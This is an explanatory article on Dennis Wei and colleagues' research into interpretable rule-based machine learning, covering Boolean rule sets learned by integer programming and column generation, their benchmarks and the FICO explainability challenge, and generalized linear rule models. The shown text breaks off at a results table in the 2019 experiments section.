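# Dennis Wei's research on interpretable rule-based machine learning models

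## Rule-based models and Wei's first method for learning them

Dennis Wei is a researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Since about 2015 he has worked on machine learning models that make predictions using short, readable rules. A learning program extracts a handful of if-then statements for judging new cases from past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. Such a model is *directly interpretable* because a person can read the statements and apply them by hand. A large neural network is not directly interpretable, so its users have to rely on a *post hoc explanation*, which a second method produces afterwards and which may not match what the network computes.

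Wei earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at MIT in 2011 and was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan before working on trustworthy AI at IBM. All of his research on rules is joint work. He developed the first method with Guolong Su of MIT and the IBM researchers Kush Varshney and Dmitry Malioutov. His main collaborators on the later methods are Sanjeeb Dash and Oktay Günlük, along with Tian Gao for linear models built from rules and Connor Lawless of Cornell University for rule sets with fairness constraints. His newer papers, which the ACL Anthology lists under *Dennis Wei*, are about language models, including how to steer them or make them unlearn something.

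### Rule sets and their relatives

Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, give the example of a model that labels a credit applicant high-risk if they have fewer than five accounts, or if they have seven or more accounts and owe more than $1,000. Each yes-or-no test on one feature, such as "debt is above $1,000", is a *condition*. AND joins conditions into a *rule*, and OR joins rules into a *rule set*, which predicts "yes" when at least one rule holds. The order of the rules doesn't matter. Papers in the field also call a rule a clause or a conjunction, and a rule set a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

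Negating any OR of ANDs gives an AND of ORs, also called conjunctive normal form, and vice versa. Negating the credit example gives a test for low risk: the applicant has at least five accounts, AND either has fewer than seven accounts or owes $1,000 or less. A program that learns one form can therefore learn the other if the features and labels in the data are reversed. *MLIC* (Malioutov and Meel, 2018) gives an AND of ORs that separates one species of iris from two others. It has three requirements, and a flower can meet the first through its sepal length, sepal width or petal width. Wei's experiments on rule sets use the OR of ANDs.

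A *decision list* arranges rules in a fixed IF-ELSE sequence. The credit example would become: fewer than five accounts, high; otherwise fewer than seven, low; otherwise debt above $1,000, high; otherwise low. The third line is misleading on its own because it applies only to applicants not covered by the first two. Dash and colleagues cite a user study that measured the extra effort this requires of readers. A *decision tree* is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Each path through a tree amounts to a rule, so a tree can be converted into a rule set, but Malioutov and Meel point out that the conversion lengthens the model and that some short rules need a very complex tree.

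### From raw data to conditions

Real data contain ages, incomes and job titles, which must be converted into yes-or-no features for the learning program. The standard method for categories is to create one feature per category, so a colour that can be red, green or blue becomes three features, exactly one of which is true. Dash and colleagues also add the negation of each feature ("colour is not red"). They compare numbers with thresholds at the sample deciles, which divide the sample into ten equal parts. Each threshold gives two features, "at most this value" and "more than this value".

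The conversion discards differences within a band. Malioutov and Meel expect this to cause little or no loss of accuracy, and think coarse bands such as five-year age groups make the rules easier to read. The bigger concern is the number of features the conversion creates. In their experiments, the Ionosphere data set, a common benchmark with about 350 cases, has 564 yes-or-no features after conversion.

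Dash and colleagues measure the length of a rule set by its *complexity*, which is the number of rules plus the total number of conditions in them. The credit example has two rules and three conditions, so its complexity is 5. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, show a rule set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. One rule requires at least three priors, an age of 45 or less and a "yes" on a feature called Score Factor. The other requires at least 20 priors and an age of 45 or more. This rule set has two rules and five conditions, so its complexity is 7.

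### Why the search is hard

With *d* yes-or-no features there are up to 2^*d* − 1 possible rules, one for every non-empty selection of features. That is just over a million rules for 20 features and about 2 × 10^40 for 134, the number of features Malioutov and Meel report for a data set on diabetes among the Pima people. The learner must also choose a good combination of rules. Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov (2016), in *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, note that even learning a single rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The same exponential growth is still an obstacle to exact learning for a related class of models, according to *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026).

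Most practical programs therefore take a shortcut. RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995 and which is still a standard point of comparison, works greedily: it learns one rule, sets aside the cases that rule covers, and repeats the process on the rest. This is fast but can produce longer rule sets than necessary. On a data set about the hardware site Tom's Hardware, Malioutov and Meel found that RIPPER used 57.5 conditions to reach 96.8% accuracy, while their own method, which gives the whole problem to a logic solver, reached 96.9% with four. On the Adult data, however, RIPPER was 85.2% accurate, while the solver, which ran into its time limit, reached only 75.5%.

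The other shortcut is to collect a pool of promising rules first and then choose among them. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2017) do this in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification*, with a method called Bayesian Rule Sets. They mine the data for combinations of conditions that occur often, then run a randomized search for a selection that fits the data and has roughly the size and shape the user wants. They prove that, under their scoring, sufficiently rare rules cannot belong to the best set, so it is safe to drop them, but no such proof justifies capping the length of rules. When Dash and colleagues ran the method with its recommended settings, mining stopped at three conditions per rule, which excluded even good rules with four, and a filter then cut the pool to 5,000.

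### Integer programs and linear relaxations

Wei and his co-authors instead used mathematical optimization. Solving a *linear program* means finding values of variables that minimize a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums of the same variables within given limits. Standard software can solve very large linear programs. An *integer program* also requires some variables to be whole numbers, which makes it far harder to solve in general. Rule learning fits the integer format well because a condition is either in a rule (1) or not (0). Lawless and colleagues observe that industry routinely uses integer programs for scheduling and logistics, but that they are less common in machine learning, partly because large data sets lead to unmanageably large programs.

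The usual first step is to solve the *linear relaxation*, an easier problem in which the 0-or-1 variables can take any value from 0 to 1. Its solution may not be a usable rule set. Suppose there are three cases to cover and three candidate rules, where rule A covers cases 1 and 2, rule B covers 2 and 3, and rule C covers 1 and 3. The smallest rule set that covers every case has two rules. The relaxation's best solution is half of each rule, for a total of 1.5, because every case is then covered by two halves. This total gives a lower bound, since no real rule set can have fewer than 1.5 rules and therefore none can have fewer than two. But half a rule can't be used to make decisions. Rounding the halves up gives three rules, one more than necessary, and rounding them down gives none.

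### The method of 2015 and 2016

In *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2015) fix the number of rules at *R* and then look for the best conditions to put in each. In their papers, they work out the algebra for an AND of ORs and negate the result to get a rule set. The description below is written directly for rule sets.

Let *f*(*i*, *r*) be the number of conditions in rule *r* that case *i* fails. A rule covers a case when this number is zero. The aim is to minimize

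$$\sum_{i \in P} \min_{r} f(i,r) \;+\; \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \max\{0,\, 1 - f(i,r)\} \;+\; \theta \cdot (\text{total number of conditions}),$$

where *P* is the set of positive cases, *N* the set of negative ones, and θ a price per condition that the user sets. The first two terms count how many changes would correct the rule set on each case. For a positive case that no rule covers, one would delete the failed conditions from whichever rule comes closest. For a negative case, one would add a condition to every rule that wrongly covers it.

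Take the recidivism example again, and a 30-year-old with one prior and a "no" on Score Factor who did reoffend. This person misses each rule by two conditions, so the error is 2. With four priors he or she would miss the first rule by only one condition, and the error would be 1. In the other direction, a defendant aged exactly 45 with 25 priors and a "yes" on Score Factor satisfies both rules, and if that defendant does not reoffend the error is again 2. Ordinary error counting would score a flat 1 each time. Su and colleagues want the finer scale because their procedures improve a rule set step by step, and it helps to prefer the wrong answer that is closer to right. (Wei's later work keeps the charge for wrongly covered cases and simplifies the other.)

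If *R* is 1, the formula reduces to the one Malioutov and Varshney used for single rules in *Exact Rule Learning via Boolean Compressed Sensing* (2013), and its relaxation is a linear program. They also derived conditions under which the relaxation recovers the true rule exactly, though Su and colleagues doubt that noisy real data will always meet them. With several rules, the relaxation is no longer a linear program because the first term contains a minimum over *r*. The method therefore splits the problem into one-rule problems in one of two ways.

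*Block coordinate descent* relearns one rule at a time, keeping the others fixed. It sets aside the positive cases that another rule already covers, then solves the one-rule linear program on the remaining positives and all the negatives. In the experiments, the algorithm tried this for each rule and kept the update that lowered the overall objective most. RIPPER also sets covered cases aside, but it grows each rule greedily, one condition at a time, while the linear program optimizes over all of a rule's possible conditions together.

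*Alternating minimization* relearns all the rules at once. It first assigns each positive case to the rule that comes closest to covering it, breaking ties by comparing the case with the average of the cases in each rule's group. It then relearns each rule by solving a separate linear program with that rule's assigned positives and all the negatives. It reassigns the positives using the new rules and repeats the cycle, up to 100 times in the experiments.

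Both procedures start from a greedy one-pass solution and have to turn fractions back into whole conditions. Rounding at a cutoff tends to leave redundant conditions, such as "cholesterol below 160" next to "cholesterol below 180". Su and colleagues instead go through the original features one by one and try only non-redundant combinations of thresholds. On the Sonar data, with two rules, this change alone cut the error of the greedy starting method from 29.8% to 23.6%.

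The 2015 paper also reports tests of a more obvious method, simply counting classification errors and relaxing the whole problem into a single linear program. This worked less well, and the solutions tended to be fractional, which made their errors look close to zero when they were not.

### How it performed

Wei and colleagues tested the two procedures on 10 public data sets with at most five rules, choosing the parameter θ by a second round of cross-validation within the training data. The 2015 figures are more favorable because they are the lowest test errors over 18 values of θ. The most important comparison is with RIPPER and C5.0, a commercial decision-tree program that can output rules. The table shows average ranks over the 10 data sets, among eight methods for error and six for size. Lower ranks are better.

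| Method | Error rank | Size rank | MAGIC error | MAGIC conditions | Musk error | Musk conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block coordinate descent | 3.1 | 3.1 | 17.4% | 11.4 | 7.5% | 26.5 |
| Alternating minimization | 3.2 | 3.4 | 17.0% | 22.3 | 3.6% | 63.7 |
| C5.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 14.1% | 366.7 | 3.1% | 155.1 |
| RIPPER | 2.8 | 3.4 | 15.1% | 110.0 | 3.7% | 92.0 |

These 2016 results are respectable but not decisive. On MAGIC, a large set of gamma-ray telescope recordings, the method's error was two or three points higher, but its rule sets were short enough for a person to read, unlike one with 367 conditions. Its size advantage over RIPPER comes almost entirely from the two large data sets. On the eight smaller ones, Wei and his coauthors report that RIPPER was slightly more accurate, and it needed only four to eight conditions.

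On two data sets, the new procedures returned no conditions, so they made the same prediction for every case. On one of these data sets, which covers liver patients, this empty model had an error of 28.6%, compared with 30.5% for C5.0 with 45.5 conditions and 31.9% for RIPPER with seven.

The paper prints one learned rule set in full, for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. It is short, with two rules and five conditions, but one condition is a "recurrence period density entropy" below 0.480. Measuring complexity by the number of conditions counts this the same as "age is 45 or less", even though it is harder to understand.

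Fixing *R*, the number of rules, in advance limited the method because the best number differed between data sets. In the 2015 experiments, two rules worked best on the Pima data, and allowing more made predictions on new cases worse, while on a liver data set the error was still falling at five rules. Wei and his coauthors partly addressed this by adding a dummy condition that no case can meet. A rule that contains it covers no cases and drops out, so the model can use fewer than *R* rules but never more.

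Both procedures also made errors when *R* was larger than necessary. Dash and colleagues later reran them with up to 10 rules allowed on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where eight rules of three conditions each, one per winning line, identify every win for X. Alternating minimization classified 84.3% of the boards correctly and block coordinate descent 81.5%. Each procedure solves a series of small relaxed problems and rounds the fractions as it goes, and neither bounds how far the final rule set is from the best one.

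## Learning rule sets by column generation

Dash and colleagues removed the fixed number of rules. Their integer program has a separate 0-or-1 variable for every possible rule, and the user limits only the total complexity. For most real data, the program has too many variables for a computer to write out in full. Column generation avoids this problem by adding only rules that can improve the solution.

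### The integer program

Let *K* be the set of all possible rules and *K*ᵢ the rules that case *i* satisfies. The variable *w*ₖ is 1 if the rule set includes rule *k*, and *c*ₖ is that rule's complexity, which is one plus its number of conditions. For a positive case, ξᵢ is 1 if no chosen rule covers it. With *P* and *N* again standing for the positive and negative cases, the program is

$$\min \; \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k$$

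subject to

$$\xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \;\; (i \in P), \qquad \sum_{k \in K} c_k w_k \le C, \qquad \xi_i \ge 0, \qquad w_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

The quantity to minimize is the *Hamming loss*: one point for each positive case that no rule covers, plus one point for each rule that wrongly covers a negative case. Only the first part differs from the 2015 method: a missed positive now always costs one point, however close it came to satisfying a rule. The first constraint makes every positive case either satisfy a chosen rule or count as an error. (One of the people who reviewed Dash and colleagues' submission to the machine learning conference NeurIPS noticed that the draft lacked ξᵢ ≥ 0. Without it, a positive case that satisfies two rules would count as minus one error.)

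The second constraint caps the complexity at *C*. A cap of 8, for example, allows two rules of three conditions each. The program could penalize complexity instead, but the authors preferred a cap because it gives the user more direct control.

### Dual values, reduced cost and pricing

Column generation starts with few or no rules and solves the linear relaxation using only those rules. The solver also returns a *dual value* for each constraint, which is the rate at which the loss would fall if that constraint were loosened slightly. The dual value of positive case *i*, μᵢ, is 1 when the case currently adds a full point to the loss, so that covering it would remove that point, and 0 when covering it again would not reduce the loss. The dual value of the complexity cap, λ, is the reduction in loss from allowing one more unit of complexity, and it is zero when the cap isn't binding.

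These prices make it possible to judge a rule that is not yet in the program. Its *reduced cost* is

$$(\text{negative cases it covers}) \;-\; (\text{sum of } \mu_i \text{ over positive cases it covers}) \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{its complexity}).$$

A negative reduced cost means adding the rule may lower the loss. If λ is 0.5, a rule with three conditions has a complexity penalty of 2, so it is worth adding only if the total value of the positives it covers exceeds that of the negatives it covers by more than 2.

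The search for the rule with the lowest reduced cost is the *pricing problem*, and it is an integer program too. Let *z*ⱼ be 1 if the new rule includes condition *j*, let δᵢ be 1 if case *i* satisfies the rule, and let *S*ᵢ be the conditions that case *i* fails. The pricing problem is

$$\min \; \sum_{i \in N} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in P} \mu_i \delta_i + \lambda \Big(1 + \sum_j z_j\Big)$$

subject to

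$$\delta_i + z_j \le 1 \;\; (i \in P,\, j \in S_i), \qquad \delta_i \ge 1 - \sum_{j \in S_i} z_j \;\; (i \in N), \qquad \sum_j z_j \le D,$$

with every *z*ⱼ either 0 or 1 and every δᵢ at least 0. The objective rewards covering positives, so the first constraint stops the solver from counting a positive case as covered when the rule includes a condition that the case fails. Covering negatives costs points, so the second constraint makes the solver count a negative case unless the rule includes at least one condition that it fails. *D* limits the conditions in a single rule. The program has one variable per condition and one per case, a tiny number compared with one per possible rule.

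The computer adds the new rule to the relaxation, solves it again to get new dual values, and returns to pricing. When pricing finds no more rules to add, or time runs out, the computer restores the requirement that each *w*ₖ be 0 or 1 and picks the best combination of the rules it has generated.

### A four-point example

Lawless and colleagues illustrate the loop with four cases and two features. Two positive cases have only feature 1, the third has only feature 2, and the one negative case has neither. Each one-condition rule has complexity 2, so a cap of *C* = 4 allows two of them.

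| Rules in the program | Loss | Dual values of the three positives | Reduced cost of "feature 1" | Reduced cost of "feature 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | −1 |
| "Feature 1" | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "Feature 1", "feature 2" | 0 | not needed | not needed | not needed |

With no rules, all three positives count as errors, and each is worth one point. The rule "feature 1" covers two of them and no negatives, so it scores −2 and enters first. Those two positives are then worth zero. The third is still worth one point, so the pricing step selects "feature 2". The loss falls to 0, and the search ends because no rule set can do better.

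This works only if the relaxation puts no upper limit on the weight of a rule. Solvers normally add the limit *w*ₖ ≤ 1 automatically, and then the dual values can stay at 1, 1, 1 after "feature 1" has entered. The limit has a dual value of −2 that would cancel the rule's score, but the pricing formula omits it. Pricing therefore keeps generating "feature 1" and never reaches "feature 2". Lawless and colleagues removed the limit. In principle, a rule can then count more than once, but they never saw this in an optimal solution.

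### When the result is provably optimal

Once no missing rule has a negative reduced cost, the relaxation's solution is the best over all possible rules, including those the computer never wrote out. If its weights are whole numbers, it is the best rule set for the training data. If some are fractions, its loss, rounded up, is a lower bound on the loss of any rule set. For example, if the relaxed loss is 40.3, a final rule set with a loss of 41 is optimal, and one with a loss of 43 is at most 2 above the best possible.

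Dash and colleagues also give a bound for a search that stops early. If *v* is the latest relaxed loss and *r* the lowest reduced cost in the last round of pricing, the loss of any rule set within the cap is at least

$$\left\lceil v + \min\!\left(\tfrac{C}{2}\, r,\; 0\right) \right\rceil .$$

Every rule has a complexity of at least 2, so at most *C*/2 missing rules fit under the cap, and each can lower the loss by at most the size of *r*. With *v* = 40.3, *C* = 20 and *r* = −0.2, the bound is 39. The bound tends to be useless early in the search. After the first round of the four-point example, it is 3 − 4 = −1.

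A gap can remain because the best rule set may include rules that column generation never produced, since they did not improve the relaxation. Guaranteeing that the gap closes requires repeating column generation inside a branching search, called branch-and-price, which Dash and colleagues considered too slow. *Exact and Efficient Methods for Identifying Carcinogenic Multi-Hit Gene Combinations* (2026) uses branch-and-price for a closely related problem, finding combinations of genes linked to cancer. In that problem, the size of each combination is limited, and an exact pricing procedure makes it possible to guarantee the global optimum.

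One NeurIPS reviewer asked for the bounds from the different experiments. The 2023 paper gives one example, from the Transfusion data (748 cases), where the rule set for *C* = 15 was within 0.7% of the best possible loss. Lawless and colleagues could not compute a strong bound for medium and large data sets.

### Larger data sets

The obstacle is pricing, which another reviewer suspected was NP-hard. Lawless and colleagues later proved it by showing that pricing can encode a known hard problem, finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a feature, and each link becomes a negative case that fails exactly the two features at its ends. A rule excludes that case only if it includes at least one of those features. With no positive cases and a small penalty for length, the best rule is the shortest one that excludes every negative case, and its features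 correspond to the smallest set of points that touches every link.

Exact pricing was practical up to about 2,000 cases and a few hundred yes-or-no features. For larger problems, Dash and colleagues set time limits, which in their main experiment were 45 seconds for each round of pricing and 300 seconds overall. Stopping a pricing round early does little harm at first, because any rule with a negative reduced cost is enough to make progress. They add all such rules that the solver finds in time. For the largest data sets, they run pricing on a random sample of about 2,000 cases and, if necessary, a random selection of features.

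If the solver still finds nothing, the method switches to a faster search. The 2023 version is a *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each length. It scores the one-condition rules, extends the best 50 by one condition, keeps the best 20 of the results, and continues with narrower selections up to five conditions. Adding a condition never makes a rule cover more cases and always makes it more complex, so the search can discard a rule once its complexity penalty exceeds the benefit of the positives it covers.

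All these shortcuts remove the guarantee, since failing to find a better rule in 45 seconds doesn't prove that none exists. A third reviewer of Dash and colleagues' paper recommended publication but thought the approach suited only small and medium problems, because "truly large problems will overwhelm current LP-solvers". The reviewer who raised the hardness question thought the time limit was low, and said a bank that needed readable fraud rules would happily wait a few days. The largest benchmark was the Adult data, with 48,842 cases and 249 yes-or-no features, which is fairly small for machine learning.

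### The price of Hamming loss

Users care about the number of wrong predictions, but a program that counts each wrong prediction once needs a separate constraint for every pairing of a negative case with a rule it satisfies. Minimizing Hamming loss instead avoids these constraints, but Lawless and colleagues prove that the resulting rule set can be arbitrarily worse.

The smallest version of their construction has six features, four positive cases that each have a different three of the first four features, and two negative cases that have all four. The candidates are the four rules that require exactly three of these features, so each covers one positive case and both negatives. Using all four rules gets only the two negatives wrong. But under Hamming loss each rule removes one point and adds two, so the optimum is the empty rule set, which gets all four positives wrong. With 20 features,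 the same construction has 43,758 positive cases, and the empty set makes 43,758 errors while using all the candidate rules makes two. This gap depends on the restricted list of candidates, because a rule with just one of the conditions would cover more than half of the positives and add the same two points.

In practice, the two objectives differed little in accuracy. Lawless and colleagues took a fixed pool of rules from random forests, without column generation, and chose among them under each objective on 100 random splits of the data. On Adult, both objectives gave 82.8% accuracy on new cases, but the solver took 1.9 seconds on average with Hamming loss and 278.5 seconds with plain error counting. On the MAGIC telescope data, Hamming loss gave 83.4% accuracy and took 7.0 seconds, while plain error counting gave 83.6% and took 270.4 seconds. The runs had a time limit, so plain error counting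 may not have reached its best result on these large data sets. The small Heart data set is a cleaner test because both programs finished in under a second, and plain error counting was 0.8 percentage points more accurate there.

The 2023 paper also recovers some of the difference with almost no extra computation. The solver finds many valid rule sets while making the final selection, and the authors keep the one with the fewest wrong predictions on the training data. This raised accuracy on new cases from 73.8% to 75.2% on Pima but lowered it by a point on Heart.

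### Accuracy and length

The main experiment compared column generation with Bayesian Rule Sets and the two procedures from 2016. It varied each method's complexity setting and plotted accuracy on new cases against complexity. In the first preprint by Dash and colleagues, column generation had a consistently higher curve than the other methods on 7 of 15 data sets. The 2023 paper added credit data from the scoring company FICO, bringing the count to 8 of 16. Each of the other methods had the best curve, alone or jointly, on only one or two data sets. Column generation did less well on the data sets with thousands of features, and on some others the 2016 procedures were more accurate when the rule sets had to be very short.

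In a second experiment, the researchers used cross-validation to choose the complexity setting for accuracy alone. The table gives accuracy on new cases, with complexity in parentheses. Random forests, which here combine 100 decision trees, are not readable and serve as an accuracy benchmark.

| Data set | Column generation | RIPPER | Alternating minimization | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
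| FICO credit | 71.7% (13) | 71.8% (88) | 71.2% (9) | 73.1% |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% (10) | 89.9% (56) | 90.0% (7) | 88.7% |
| MAGIC | 85.3% (93) | 84.5% (177) | 80.7% (12) | 86.6% |
| Adult | 83.5% (88) | 83.6% (133) | 83.0% (15) | 84.7% |
| Heart | 78.9% (11) | 79.3% (16) | 72.9% (12) | 82.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% (32) | 98.2% (33) | 84.3% (25) | 98.8% |

RIPPER was more accurate on eight of the 16 data sets and column generation on seven, with one tie. Column generation was never more than a point less accurate, and its rule sets were usually much shorter on the larger data sets. The most striking result was on FICO, where its rule set was a seventh as complex as RIPPER's and only a tenth of a point less accurate. On tic-tac-toe, column generation found all eight winning lines.

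Accuracy alone overstates column generation's advantage over alternating minimization. On Adult, column generation gained half a point by using a rule set almost six times as complex, and a rule set with a complexity of 88 is too large to take in at a glance. Choosing the setting by cross-validation also lowered accuracy somewhat. On Heart, the best point on the first experiment's curve was 81.3%, but the setting chosen by cross-validation reached 78.9%. Dash and colleagues attribute this loss to noisy estimates on small data sets and, on large ones, to the tighter time limits they needed when solving so many instances.

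### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO invited teams to build accurate and explainable models from the credit histories of 10,459 people. The task was to predict whether a person would repay. Lawless and colleagues report that this rule set, learned by column generation, won. It predicts good repayment if either rule holds:

- at least 23 satisfactory accounts, AND a risk estimate of at least 70, AND a revolving balance of at most 63% of the credit limit; OR
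- at most 22 satisfactory accounts, AND a risk estimate of at least 76, AND a revolving balance of at most 78% of the credit limit.

A higher risk estimate is better. People with fewer accounts may carry somewhat more debt, but they need a higher risk estimate. The model has a complexity of 8. Two of its six conditions use the risk estimate, which combines several other risk markers, so they are harder to interpret than they look.

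According to FICO, the winning team scored highest in an empirical evaluation of how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction. The score also accounted for how long the explanations took to read. These criteria favor a model of two short rules. They measure the model's value to specialists, and a loan applicant might judge it differently.

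### The released code and later rule learners

IBM released a different version of the method from the one that produced these results. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduced IBM's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360, describes it as a "light" version that doesn't use an integer programming solver. The published algorithm relies on the commercial solver CPLEX, whose price would have kept many users away. The light version still solves the linear relaxation exactly, but it uses beam search both for pricing and for the final choice among the generated rules. Beam search can miss an improving rule, so the light version can't prove optimality even on small data sets.

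The toolkit also replaces the cap *C* with a fixed penalty per rule plus a penalty per condition. A user who wants a complexity of at most 10 has to try different penalties until the rule set is short enough. On the 15 data sets of the 2018 paper, the light version traded off accuracy and complexity less well on average than the published algorithm, but better than Bayesian Rule Sets and the 2016 procedures. A benchmark that runs the toolkit's code therefore understates the published algorithm's performance.

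*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) compares its exact approach to rule learning with a logic-solver method, a learner of locally optimal rules called LORD, RIPPER and the decision-tree program CART. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) compares its method with RIPPER, DefragTrees and Interpretable Decision Sets (2016). It takes its candidate rules from a pool mined in advance from boosted decision trees, a step that column generation avoids.

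RIPPER and Interpretable Decision Sets provide only a weak indirect link. Lawless and colleagues ran Interpretable Decision Sets on seven data sets, and column generation was more accurate on six of them, with 85.3% accuracy on MAGIC compared with 72.0%. But the Interpretable Decision Sets code they used could not handle more than about 1,000 candidate rules in reasonable time, and they suspected that it was poorly suited to their threshold conditions.

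Other researchers have questioned the form of the model. A doctor might diagnose a disease when at least three of five symptoms are present. Writing this as a rule set takes ten rules, one for each combination of three symptoms. Its complexity is 40, and no learning algorithm can shorten it. In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) therefore add operators such as "at least three of these" to AND and OR. Their formula for this example is a single line, while a decision tree they trained on it needed 19 questions. The larger space of formulas no longer fits a standard integer program, so they search it by making small random changes to a formula.

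## Linear models built from rules

A rule set can only output yes or no. A lender setting an interest rate needs the probability of default, and a hospital planning its beds needs to know how many days a patient is likely to stay. *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (Wei, Dash and colleagues, 2019) keeps the rules but gives each one a numerical weight. The resulting model, called a *rule ensemble*, adds up the weights of all the rules that hold for a case.

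Weighted sums also reduce the number of rules needed for the disease whose diagnosis requires three of five symptoms. A rule set needs ten rules, but a rule ensemble needs only five, each with one condition. If every rule has a weight of 1 and the model adds a constant of −2.5, the sum is above zero exactly when at least three symptoms are present.

### From weights to predictions

In *linear regression*, the sum is the prediction, such as a number of days. In *logistic regression*, the model passes the sum η through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*^−η), to get a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

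Let η*ᵢ* be the sum for case *i*, *yᵢ* its actual outcome, β*ₖ* the weight of rule *k* and *n* the number of cases. For linear regression, Wei and his coauthors choose the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(y_i-\eta_i)^2 \;+\; \sum_{k}\lambda_k\,|\beta_k| .$$

For logistic regression, where *yᵢ* is 0 or 1, they minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1+e^{(-1)^{y_i}\,\eta_i}\right) \;+\; \sum_{k}\lambda_k\,|\beta_k| .$$

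The first part of each formula is the negative log-likelihood (up to constants), which is larger when the model assigns lower probability to the observed outcomes. If a borrower defaults, the penalty is about 0.13 for a model that gave default an 88% probability and about 2.1 for one that gave it 12%.

The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and keeps the model short. Longer rules have a higher penalty rate: λ*ₖ* = λ₀ + λ₁ × (number of conditions). In the experiments, λ₁ was a fifth of λ₀, so the rate for a rule with three conditions was one-third higher than for a rule with one.

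### Pricing rules by their errors

The sum includes every possible rule, so there are again far too many weights to write out. The objective is now curved, but column generation still works because the objective is also *convex*, or bowl-shaped. This means that if no small change to the weights improves a solution, no large change does either. The computer therefore only has to check whether giving a missing rule a tiny weight would lower the objective.

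That check uses each case's error *rᵢ*, which is the predicted value minus the actual one. These errors take over the job that the dual values did for rule sets. For a missing rule *k*, the computer calculates two scores:

$$\lambda_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{covered}} r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{covered}} r_i .$$

A small positive weight would improve the model if the first score is negative, and a small negative weight would if the second is. The sum includes only the cases the rule covers, but the divisor is the total number of cases, so a rule that covers very few cases enters the model only if the errors on those cases are large.

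Suppose there are four cases with errors of −2, −2, 1 and 3, and that each candidate rule has a penalty of 0.4.

| Cases the rule covers | Score for a positive weight | Score for a negative weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | −0.6 | 1.4 | Enters with a positive weight |
| First and third | 0.15 | 0.65 | Stays out |
| Fourth only | 1.15 | −0.35 | Enters with a negative weight |

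The model's predictions for the first two cases are too low, so a rule that raises both is useful. The errors of the first and third cases partly cancel, and the remaining error is too small to justify the penalty.

After adding a rule, the computer refits all the weights, calculates new errors and searches again. If an exact search finds no negative score for either sign, the weights are optimal over all possible rules. This result is stronger than the one for rule sets, where the relaxation could end in unusable fractions, because a linear model can have fractional weights. However, the guarantee covers only the penalized problem. Because the penalty shrinks the weights, the computer then refits the surviving rules without it.

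The search for the lowest score is an integer program much like the one for rule sets, solved once for each sign. In most of their experiments, Wei and his coauthors replaced it with a version of beam search, so most of the published models have no certificate of optimality. This version keeps only one candidate at each length, chosen by averaging its current score with an optimistic estimate of what one more condition could achieve. Keeping several candidates did not help. Adding several rules per round made the models longer, because the rules tended to be near-duplicates and the penalty did not reliably select among them.

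### Boosting and RuleFit

Researchers had built rule ensembles before, mainly in two ways. One is *boosting*, which adds one rule at a time to correct the current model's errors. Standard boosting never revises earlier rules, so a rule stays in the model even if later ones make it redundant. Column generation can remove such a rule by reducing its weight to zero.

The contrast does not hold for every kind of boosting. In *Totally Corrective Boosting for Regularized Risk Minimization*, Shen, Li and Barnes (2010) used column generation to refit all the weights after each addition, for any convex measure of error. Their paper predates the work of Wei and his coauthors, who wrote that they believed theirs was the first use of column generation on a nonlinear problem in machine learning. The more distinctive contribution of Wei and his coauthors is searching all possible rules for the best trade-off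 between error and length.

RuleFit, the closest earlier method, comes from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It grows many decision trees and turns every node below the top of each tree into a rule, so a tree with five end points gives eight rules. It then fits weights to all the rules, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. One example rule covers unmarried people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home, and matching it raises the odds that a person goes to bars and night clubs. Friedman and Popescu considered optimizing the rules directly but judged this "generally infeasible" for more than a few features, so RuleFit can only choose among the rules its trees produce.

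### One condition at a time

Wei and his coauthors also tested a simpler model that allows only rules with one condition. There are few enough of these rules to include them all from the start, so the model needs no column generation. It is a *generalized additive model*, which sums separate functions of single features. If a model adds 0.5 for anyone over 30 and another 0.3 for anyone over 50, the effect of age rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. A reader can view each feature's effect in its own plot.

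The simpler model cannot express an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a high balance might matter only for people with few accounts, and capturing this takes a rule with two conditions. Both models can also include numerical features in their original form, each with its own weight, so they don't have to approximate a straight line with many small steps.

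### The 2019 experiments

The tests covered the 16 classification data sets from the work on rule sets and eight regression data sets. For classification, the main measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). For regression it was *R²*, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. A model's size was a weighted count of its rules, with each rule counting as 1 plus 0.2 per condition. The comparison included boosted trees and support vector machines, which are accurate but hard to read. The table gives average ranks, and lower is better.

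| Method | Brier score | Size, classification | *R²* | Size, regression |
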